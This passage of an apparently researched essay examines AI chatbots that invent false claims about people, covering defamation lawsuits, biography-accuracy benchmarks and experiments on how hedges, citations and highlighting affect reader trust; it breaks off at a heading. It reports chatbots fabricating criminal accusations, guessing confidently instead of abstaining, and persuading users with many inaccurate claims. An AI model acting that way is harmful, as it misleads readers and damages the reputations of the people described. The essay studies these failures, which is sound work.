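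Starbuck's lawsuit alleges that Google's AI admitted to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a chatbot that he himself accused of constantly making things up. Adams let the allegation stand because, at that early stage, a Delaware court only asks whether a claim is possible. Because chatbots can invent statistics as well as convictions, the number is almost worthless as evidence of how many people read the statements unless Google's own records support it.

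The cases also can't show that the true details made anyone believe the accusations, because none of them includes a comparison with readers who saw the accusation without those details. Even a sworn statement from someone who had believed an accusation would not prove this, because people often don't know which part of a text convinced them.

### Disclaimers and belief in court

In defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage someone's reputation, courts have had to consider what readers believe. AI companies have argued that no sensible reader takes a chatbot's statements as fact, because the companies warn users about mistakes.

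In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses". According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI testified that the output itself contained warnings, contradictions and other red flags. The court also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman warns against reading too much into such a weak case, but he also points out that lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability.

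Google made a similar argument against Keene in a January 2026 brief, which Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). It claimed that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given their disclaimers. That September, Judge Thomas Durkin refused to dismiss the case. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, so the judge left the question of disclaimers for later. He also thought that someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants facts, unlike a journalist who deliberately asks a chatbot to write something. In his view, a link to a source makes a summary look as if it needs no further checking, and many ordinary users would not open the linked page unless they had a reason to doubt the summary.

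Durkin's description of ordinary users is plausible, but he had no evidence about them. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to accept Keene's version of the facts. The same was true of Adams in Starbuck's case. She declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, so Starbuck may be able to win without identifying anyone who did.

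The Munich court went further in June 2026, when it issued a preliminary injunction against Google and ruled that telling people to double-check the AI's answers was not enough to avoid liability. ASIS International reports that the court considered the Overviews "independent, new, and substantive statements" by Google, not just a list of other people's pages. MacIsaac's $1.5 million suit against Google in Ontario won't produce a ruling on any of this because a notice ending it was filed on 29 July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026).

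A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every claim, so readers can't tell which one to doubt. The courts have barely discussed this weakness. By the time readers reach the accusation, they have seen the chatbot get several things right and may conclude that the warning is a formality. Volokh quotes a warning about the same problem: "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful".

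Tedone (2026) suggests in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as people rely on AI for more everyday and professional decisions, courts will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user would not believe a chatbot.

Holmen's complaint does not depend on whether anyone believed the accusation. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI* (Smith, 2025) cites a lawyer who thought Holmen would struggle to prove defamation, partly because ChatGPT had made the accusation only to him. noyb argues that under the GDPR, it is enough that OpenAI processed false information about an identifiable person, and that no disclaimer can change that. If the Irish regulator agrees, Holmen could win without showing that anyone else had read the story.

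## Tests of how accurately language models write about people

To estimate how often chatbots invent things about people, researchers have a model write about many people and then check every claim. Lawsuits can't provide this rate because people don't sue over correct biographies. The tests show how often true and false claims appear together, and which claims a reader has most reason to doubt. They don't measure readers' beliefs, so they can't show whether the correct claims made the false ones more convincing.

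### Scoring a biography claim by claim

Min and colleagues first carried out FActScore, the best-known of these tests, by hand:

1. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from many countries and professions, some famous and some obscure.
2. They gave a model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, and set aside the replies in which the model declined.
3. Paid annotators split each biography into atomic claims, starting from a draft that a language model had made.
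4. Other annotators looked up each claim in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.
5. The researchers worked out the supported share of each biography and averaged the shares.

A model with 30 supported claims out of 40 in one biography and 10 out of 20 in another would score 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. The three commercial systems they tested in 2023 did poorly by today's standards:

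| System | Share of people it wrote about | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, which searched the web | 90.7% | 71.5% |

ChatGPT declined to write about one person in seven, and the score excludes those refusals. A model could therefore score 100% by writing accurately about one famous person and declining to write about anyone else.

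PerplexityAI's score of 71.5% looks surprisingly low, given that it could have copied Wikipedia. Much of the shortfall came from irrelevant claims, which count against a system. PerplexityAI often pasted in search results that had little to do with the person. About 85% of its relevant claims had support, compared with about 65% of ChatGPT's. PerplexityAI's citations didn't help identify unsupported sentences, since it attached them to 37.6% of those sentences and 36.0% of supported ones.

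The most relevant finding for Ms A is that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appeared most often in training text to 16% for those who appeared least. PerplexityAI's score also fell, by half, even though it searches the web. Even the most obscure person in the sample had a Wikipedia page, but Ms A has none, so she is probably harder to write about than anyone in the test. An annotator who looked her up in Wikipedia would find nothing to check the claims against.

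Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. The scores can be close even when individual verdicts are wrong, because a checker that wrongly passes one claim and wrongly fails another still gets the total right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with access to the whole internet check 786 claims. FActScore's verdicts matched theirs only 70% of the time.

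The main reason was that FActScore consults a single Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this but Flaherty's doesn't, so the claim failed. Zhao and colleagues' checker searches Google when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, and its verdicts matched people's 89% of the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) adds that FActScore's way of splitting text works only for biographies, and describes a successor, VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims.

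### How newer models do

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that came out with GPT-5, includes FActScore's biography prompts and two sets of prompts from another test, LongFact. One asks about broad concepts and the other about particular things, such as people and places. OpenAI gives these error rates for models without web access:

| Model | Concepts | Particular things | Biographies |
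|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |

(The rates come from a bar chart, and this table assumes that the bars follow the order of the legend. The card's text confirms only the gap between gpt-5-thinking and o3.)

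Every model had its highest rate of errors per claim in biographies. The two worst, o3 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They did far worse than the older GPT-4o, so a newer or more elaborate model does not necessarily write more accurate biographies.

The 3.7% error rate isn't comparable with the 41.7% implied by ChatGPT's 2023 score of 58.3%, because the two tests graded claims differently. OpenAI used one run of o3 to list the relevant claims and others to search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure. Min and colleagues applied a stricter standard by checking whether Wikipedia supported each claim. OpenAI's method could easily mark an invented conviction "unsure", because a web search rarely proves that a trial never took place. The chart also omits how often each model declined to answer and how many claims it made,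 which Min and colleagues recommend reporting alongside the score.

Even at a 3.7% error rate, a biography of ten claims would contain at least one error 31% of the time if errors were independent. At o4-mini's rate, it would contain one 99% of the time. But errors are more common for obscure people, so the risk is lower for a film star and higher for someone like Ms A. Most errors are also much more mundane than an invented crime. In Min and colleagues' sample of PerplexityAI's mistakes, one biography gave the wrong year for a fighter's citizenship and another changed a baseball player's "Pitcher of the Week" award to "Pitcher of the Year". OpenAI's figures don't separate mistakes like these from false accusations, so they can't show how often a model invents a conviction.

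A model writing a biography can also choose which facts to mention. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on which o4-mini rarely abstained, each question calls for a specific fact. gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of these questions wrongly, only slightly better than o3's 46%. It answered 55% correctly, so it abstained on only about 5%. The man might therefore get an accurate biography if he asks who Ms A is, but a fabricated answer if he asks what she was doing in 2019.

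OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) tests models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on these than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adds a set of fact-heavy conversations and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets, an updated Sol had an error rate roughly 60% lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports another substantial drop in errors on the flagged conversations. OpenAI picks these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the results are better evidence of progress than of how often an ordinary user encounters an error.

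OpenAI has published a single headline hallucination rate for Astra, but outsiders know little about what it measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the launch announcement first gave a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. The figures dropped to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later went back up. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Newer models clearly make fewer factual errors than those of 2025, but it is unknown how much of that improvement extends to claims about private people.

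### The harmful biography can get the higher score

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, a stated assumption of the method. Nine of the ten claims about Ms A are true and only the fraud is false, so her biography scores 0.90. Suppose a second chatbot leaves out the fraud but gives her three children instead of two. It makes nine claims, of which eight are true, and scores 0.89. The biography that falsely calls her a criminal therefore scores slightly higher than the one that gets the number of her children wrong.

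Weighting the claims by importance can correct the ranking. If the central claim counts ten times as much as a detail, the first biography gets 9 points out of 19, or 0.47, while the second stays at 0.89. The choice of ten is arbitrary, because the right weight depends on what the reader is deciding. With a weight of 100, the first biography would score 0.08.

Wanner and colleagues measured how badly equal weighting performs. They took 6,733 questions, had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph, and then had it falsify the one fact that mattered most while changing as little else as possible. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, "Apache" became "Sioux" in the opening words. They then scored both versions, first with FActScore and then by counting only the claims that a model had labelled vital:

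| Type of question | Claims counted | Original answer | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | All | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| One right answer | Vital only | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Open-ended | All | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | Vital only | 82.7% | 75.4% |

So an answer can lose just six points even if it gets the only thing the user asked about wrong. Counting only vital claims makes the loss four times as large for questions with one right answer, but hardly helps with open-ended questions, which included 500 requests for biographies. The labelling model marked about 11 claims as vital in a typical open-ended answer, so making one of them false lowers the score by less than 0.1. If the model labelled only Ms A's job, her practice and her conviction as vital, her biography would score 0.67.

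Wanner and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing rule, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. It caught 74% of the falsified open-ended answers but also flagged 53% of the originals. Some of those originals will have contained real errors, but people would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on half of all answers.

They argue that weighting by importance matches how users react, because errors in vital information undermine trust more than errors in details. Their experiment did not include users, and the mock-jury research gives a reason to doubt their claim. In Berman's mock robbery trial, contradictions about the surroundings reduced the witness's credibility as much as contradictions about the robber did.

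Other ways of weighting claims by importance could make matters worse for Ms A. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a method that asks several models the same question and gives a claim more weight the more of them make it. This works for encyclopedia topics, where models tend to agree on the main points, but a conviction that one chatbot invented would probably appear in few or none of the other answers, so it would get little weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) gives core biographical details more weight than peripheral ones, but only when measuring recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. An important falsehood therefore lowers a biography's score no more than a trivial one.

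Equal weighting also makes the score easy to inflate. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that a model could score 100% by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text could score above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. Adding ten such statements to Ms A's biography would raise its score from 0.90 to 0.95 without removing the accusation.

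Their remedy is a filter that runs before the checking. It starts from a list of things that are true of nearly anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists and breathes. It then estimates how surprising each claim would be to someone who knew only those things, and keeps the most informative set in which no claim follows from another. The filter would remove the padding from Ms A's biography but probably keep all ten original claims, since each adds something new. Her score would return to 0.90. The filter therefore stops padding from raising the score, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive to harm.

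### True of someone else

Suppose a court convicted another woman with Ms A's name of fraud in 2019. A checker who takes each claim separately might accept a newspaper report about the other woman as support for claim 10. The biography would then score 100%, so merging namesakes, the error that lost MacIsaac a concert, would have raised its score.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a paragraph in which the open model Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages for two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man in American football who died in 1970. The model had combined them into one person who never existed, but the paragraph earned a perfect FActScore because one page or the other supported every claim.

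In the revised test, D-FActScore, annotators first judge how many people the text seems to describe. They put two claims in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person. They then find the real person who best fits each group and check all its claims against that person's page alone. A biography of John Hemming that mixed up three men scored 71%, down from 100% on the original test. A text about two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president and a politician, kept its score of 87% because it made clear that they were different people.

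To test whether models mix up people who share a name, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for the name and asked for one biography. When people did the scoring, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for the open models Llama and Tulu. ChatGPT kept namesakes apart much better. The weaker models mixed people up even though the passages had titles that distinguished them, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". These models are now old, and Chiang and Lee deliberately chose difficult names, so their figures don't show how often a current chatbot merges people.

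D-FActScore would bring the score for Ms A's biography back to 0.90 if she had a page. If only the convicted woman had a page, annotators would match the biography to her, marking most or all of the true claims as wrong and the false one as right.

### Checking a life that isn't in Wikipedia

To test what a model writes about someone without an encyclopedia page, researchers need some other record of that person's life. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, used her own. In 2025 she had ChatGPT draft a gift book of 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year, each built around an anecdote from her life. A year later, a language model compared every anecdote with her memoirs, published writing, talks and other records:

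| Result of the check | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Nothing in the records to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| The records contradict it | 19 | 5.2% |

Renze's headline figure, that 96.7% of the days failed, combines the last three rows, but the records proved only 5.2% of the days wrong. An unconfirmed scene may have happened, since nobody keeps a record of every awkward meeting. The false claims that kept coming back were still serious for a memoir, including children she doesn't have and a car crash she was never in.

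The second row shows the same mixture as Ms A's biography, with real employers and places surrounding events that nobody can trace. It is also the least certain row. When two other AI raters judged samples of 60 days, the share in this category varied from 43% to 82% depending on the rater. The original checker also treated some true statements about Renze's education as false until she confirmed them.

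The task explains much of the failure rate. ChatGPT received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not Renze's records. Asking for 366 personal anecdotes without those records is close to asking for fiction, whereas the man only asked who Ms A was. None of the scenes that more recent models wrote from the same inputs passed the check. When Renze supplied excerpts from her records, 83.3% of the scenes still failed. The 12 scenes that the records confirmed were almost all about her public career or stories she had told publicly for years.

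### Why the familiar parts come out right

Renze's confirmed scenes fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess at what their training text rarely mentions. Their bound for facts seen once builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample belong to people who appear in it only once, about 20% of the next birthdays to turn up will belong to people who aren't in it, and a model trained on the sample can only guess at those.

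The full theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, so that no pattern can help. It states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are the only one about their question, w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, w is 364. With a billion examples and s at 20%, the bound is 19% minus δ, so a well-calibrated model would have to get nearly a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage of training. A badly calibrated model can have an error rate below the bound, for example if it answers "I don't know" to everything.

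The bound is less useful for accusations. "Does Ms A have a conviction?" has only one wrong answer, so w is 1, the right-hand side falls below zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Convictions aren't random either. Most people have none, and a model that had learned this would usually be right to guess that Ms A has none. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why a model gets the date of a trial wrong than why it invents a trial. A model may invent one because private people often get into the news through a crime, which makes a crime a likely continuation after an unfamiliar name, but none of these studies tested that.

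Chatbots can sound confident even when they are guessing. In May 2025 the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title and date (2002, 2005 and 2007). The titles were all plausible for someone in machine learning, but every title and date was wrong. Kalai had finished in 2001. All three chatbots would have done better to decline. Anthropic found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name can switch off the default of declining to answer, which suggests one reason a model might guess instead. If other models have the same mechanism, people who are slightly known may be at more risk of fabricated claims than people who are completely unknown.

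Later training has not fully corrected this. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. A guess with a 90% chance of being right then gains nothing on average, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. In general, the penalty for a confidence threshold of t is t/(1 − t). A developer who wanted a model to be 99% sure before accusing anyone of a crime would set the penalty at 99 points. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical in general to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. Accusing a named person of a serious crime may be an easier case than most, since nearly any reader would take the accusation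 seriously.

Asking a model for a long answer also pushes it towards guessing. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people used by Min and colleagues, at five lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the 500-word biographies contain nearly nine times as many errors as the 100-word ones.

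Min and colleagues noticed that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate. They suggested that writers generally mention well-known facts first, and that one error might lead to another. Zhao and colleagues tested the second idea by planting an error in the opening sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and having GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before, at 91.2% compared with 90.8%. The length of the preceding text made no difference either. Accuracy fell most when the model had to keep writing about one subject, so they concluded that it runs out of facts it can state reliably and moves on to less reliable ones.

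In the unaltered biographies, 97% of the claims in the first sentence had support, compared with about 91% in the rest. Unfortunately, this means a reader who checks the opening against what he already knows is testing the part most likely to be right. The facts the man's friend told him about Ms A are also the kind that other people write down, which makes them easier for a chatbot to get right.

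The earlier calculation assumed that a chatbot with no information about convictions would still get each familiar detail right 90% of the time. If it got each one right 97% of the time, recognising all nine details should raise the man's belief in the fraud from 0.25 to only 0.29, instead of 0.41.

However, the 97% comes from people with Wikipedia pages. Without searching the web, a chatbot would seldom get nine details right about an accountant in York, so if it did, he would have better reason to trust it.

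## Experiments on what makes readers trust or doubt an AI answer

The man looking for an accountant will probably never see a chatbot's error rates, so he has to judge the reply by itself. Its length, links and tone can all affect whether he believes it, and some of these features raise readers' trust without making the answer more accurate. Developers have also tried hedges, confidence scores and highlighting to help readers doubt the claims that are likely to be wrong.

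A signal that made the man doubt every claim about Ms A equally would be no more useful than a general disclaimer. Tests of a signal therefore need to measure belief in the answer's true claims and in its false ones separately, as well as trust in the whole answer, which is all that many studies report.

### Longer answers and more facts

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model had answered a question correctly. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with the model's answers and explanations. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, because the team chose many that the models were unsure about.

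For 179 of the participants, the team varied the length of the explanation. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. Participants had more confidence in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not, a ratio that measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the increase in confidence.

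Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers of long explanations were more confident in the right one about 54% of the time, and readers of the nine-word version about 57%. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scores, which readers never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

This result seems to conflict with the source model, in which details that a reader can't recognise don't make an accusation more believable. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check an explanation, but it persuaded them anyway. However, an explanation gives reasons to believe the answer, while details about Ms A's children give no reason to believe she committed fraud. Length alone is probably not enough to persuade readers, since implausible padding didn't make false claims more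 believable in the dressing-up experiments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which people discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. In one experiment, over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

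The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With a different instruction, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore led to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about two.

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the claims more persuasive. When the team told another model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, the team found no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. The simplest explanation is that people responded to the number of facts and seldom noticed which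 were wrong.

Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but this is a correlation because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of facts. An instruction to use evidence may also change other things about a conversation. In addition, the study measured opinions about policy. If a model made nine true claims and one false one about housing, a change in the reader's opinion would not show whether they believed the false one.

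### Citations that few people open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with no citations, one or five. For 87 people, the citations were random links taken from other participants' questions. People then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10:

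| Citations | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

The gain from citations was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is less than half the effect of accurate statements in Szegőfi's first experiment. Five citations were not reliably better than one.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their numbers support this only weakly. In their analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. With groups of this size, a difference that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is. The experiment provides stronger evidence that relevant citations raise trust than that random ones do.

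Participants could see a link's address just by hovering over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about 10%. People who came across a random link trusted the chatbot's later answers about as much as before. The analysis didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the citations helped anyone tell them apart.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

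Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw an AI reply to each question, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight replies were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

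The first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while the impersonal hedges did not. The next table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. The first row shows how often people would have given the same answer without seeing the AI's.

| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
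|---|---|---|
| No AI replies | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Replies with no hedges in any of them | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

When the AI hedged in the first person, agreement fell by 3 percentage points for correct answers and 8 for wrong ones. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement by 12 and 15 points, respectively. Both kinds of hedge reduced agreement more for wrong answers, though the impersonal hedge had nearly the same effect on both. Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, well above the 35% who reached the same wrong answers unaided. These comparisons were exploratory, and the estimates are imprecise.

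The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people could not have used them to tell which replies were wrong. If people became better at rejecting wrong replies, they presumably did it by checking. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the replies with a hedge and 23% of those without. After reading "I'm not sure, but it seems a court convicted her of fraud", the man could likewise look for a record of the trial, though unlike the participants, he doesn't have to settle the question.

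The wording of a hedge strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". These rates don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A phrase that nearly eliminates reliance would also stop most readers from relying on true claims.

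Hedges should work better if they appear where the model's internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose hedge matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. But they did no better when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, probably because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. A reader of Ms A's biography has an easier task, because he can reject the fraud claim without replacing it.

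### Confidence labels and colours

A developer can print a confidence rating below the answer instead of changing the wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, such as one that said to water a snake plant every day. Some screenshots expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or the wording.

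On a five-point scale, people rated answers 3.77 for accuracy when the confidence rating was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence rating affected people's judgments as much as whether the answer was correct.

As in the hedging experiment, high and low ratings appeared regardless of whether the answer was right. But these participants were judging a screenshot of somebody else's question and had little reason to look anything up. That may be why a doubtful label didn't help them the way a hedge had helped people trying to answer medical questions. After Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer affected their trust.

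The team also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

A confidence score for the whole answer may not help readers much, even if they all understand it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones when their scores were similar.

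Colours can show a factuality score for each phrase in an AI answer. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared six ways of displaying these scores against a plain answer, and all six raised people's trust in the model. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. Some of this apparent correction would probably have happened without the scores, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the second time. It may be reasonable to trust a model more when its doubtful phrases are marked, but higher trust doesn't show that readers believed those phrases less.

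### Highlighting a doubtful claim or hiding it

In an experiment summarised by Warren and colleagues, highlighting only the doubtful passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more of the right ones. This kind of highlighting seems a natural choice for a text like Ms A's biography, where one claim in ten is false, but the summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so it is unclear whether readers gained overall. In another experiment, some participants wondered why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out.

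Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested whether leaving them out works better. They took eight biographies from Min and colleagues' hand-checked data. Each of 148 participants completed four tasks with these texts. The biographies came in five versions, shown here with a sentence about a man who studied architecture "before moving to Paris in 1950", where the move is the doubtful part:

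- the original sentence
- the move to Paris highlighted in orange
- the supported part, about architecture, highlighted in blue
- the move replaced by "[..]"
- the move made vague: "before moving to another country in the 1950s"

Readers trusted answers more when the doubtful claims were removed or made vague than in the other versions, and they thought these answers were just as good. Human annotators had found the unsupported claims and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand, so the answers that readers trusted more were also more accurate.

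An automatic checker would miss some false claims. If it removed an invented prize from Ms A's biography but left in the false conviction, readers might trust the text more and so be more likely to believe the accusation. Even when the checker catches the accusation, making it vaguer is a poor fix. "In 2019 a court convicted her of fraud" might become "she has had some legal difficulties", which is also false and could just as easily lose her the client.

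### Links for each claim

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, which most of the other signals have not clearly done. Explanations increased reliance on both, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The benefit of sources presumably depends on their quality, and broken or irrelevant links would not help.

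The usefulness of linked sources also depends on readers opening them. In the hedging experiment, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, the answer must be right. That habit would be risky if the title was about someone else with the same name.

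A link beside every claim could also make the false ones look well researched. *HoT* (2025) raises a similar concern, that highlighting the facts that support an answer may lead people to accept wrong answers. One proposed remedy is to have a second model rate each highlight and to fade the doubtful ones. In a trial without readers, that model gave its lowest rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. But it gave its highest rating to 73% of those in wrong answers, so most of them would still look sound.

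### When an unmarked claim looks checked

Suppose the chatbot highlights "the practice has four employees" as doubtful and leaves the fraud claim unmarked. The man may conclude that the fraud claim has passed a check. In a 2020 study of warnings on false news headlines, Pennycook and colleagues named this problem the *implied truth effect*. A warning on some items makes the items without one seem more accurate than they are.

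Several designers of systems that mark doubtful passages worry that readers will put too much trust in the unmarked ones. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to find uncertain passages in a model's answer, warns that readers may reasonably assume somebody has checked the rest. The danger is greatest with methods that look for disagreement between several answers to the same question. If the chatbot accused Ms A of fraud every time, such a method would find no disagreement and leave the worst claim in the biography unmarked. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for highlighting dubious reasoning on web pages, considers showing fewer highlights and letting people read a text unaided first. But readers might then form an opinion that the highlights can't change.

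None of these works tests the effect on readers of AI answers, but the hedging experiment allows a rough check. Seeing hedges on other replies did not clearly make people more likely to accept wrong replies without one, as it should have if a missing hedge made a reply look verified. The two groups that saw hedges accepted these wrong replies 56.4% and 67.2% of the time, against 67.0% for the group that saw none. For correct replies without a hedge, agreement was slightly higher in the groups that saw hedges, at 92.2% and 94.8% against 88.5%.

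So there is no sign here that hedges on some replies made other, false replies more believable. This evidence is weak, because Kim and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this effect and the estimates are imprecise. Their participants also saw eight separate replies, half of them with hedges. A single biography with one orange phrase and nine plain ones might give a much stronger impression that someone has checked the rest.

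### The experiment that is missing

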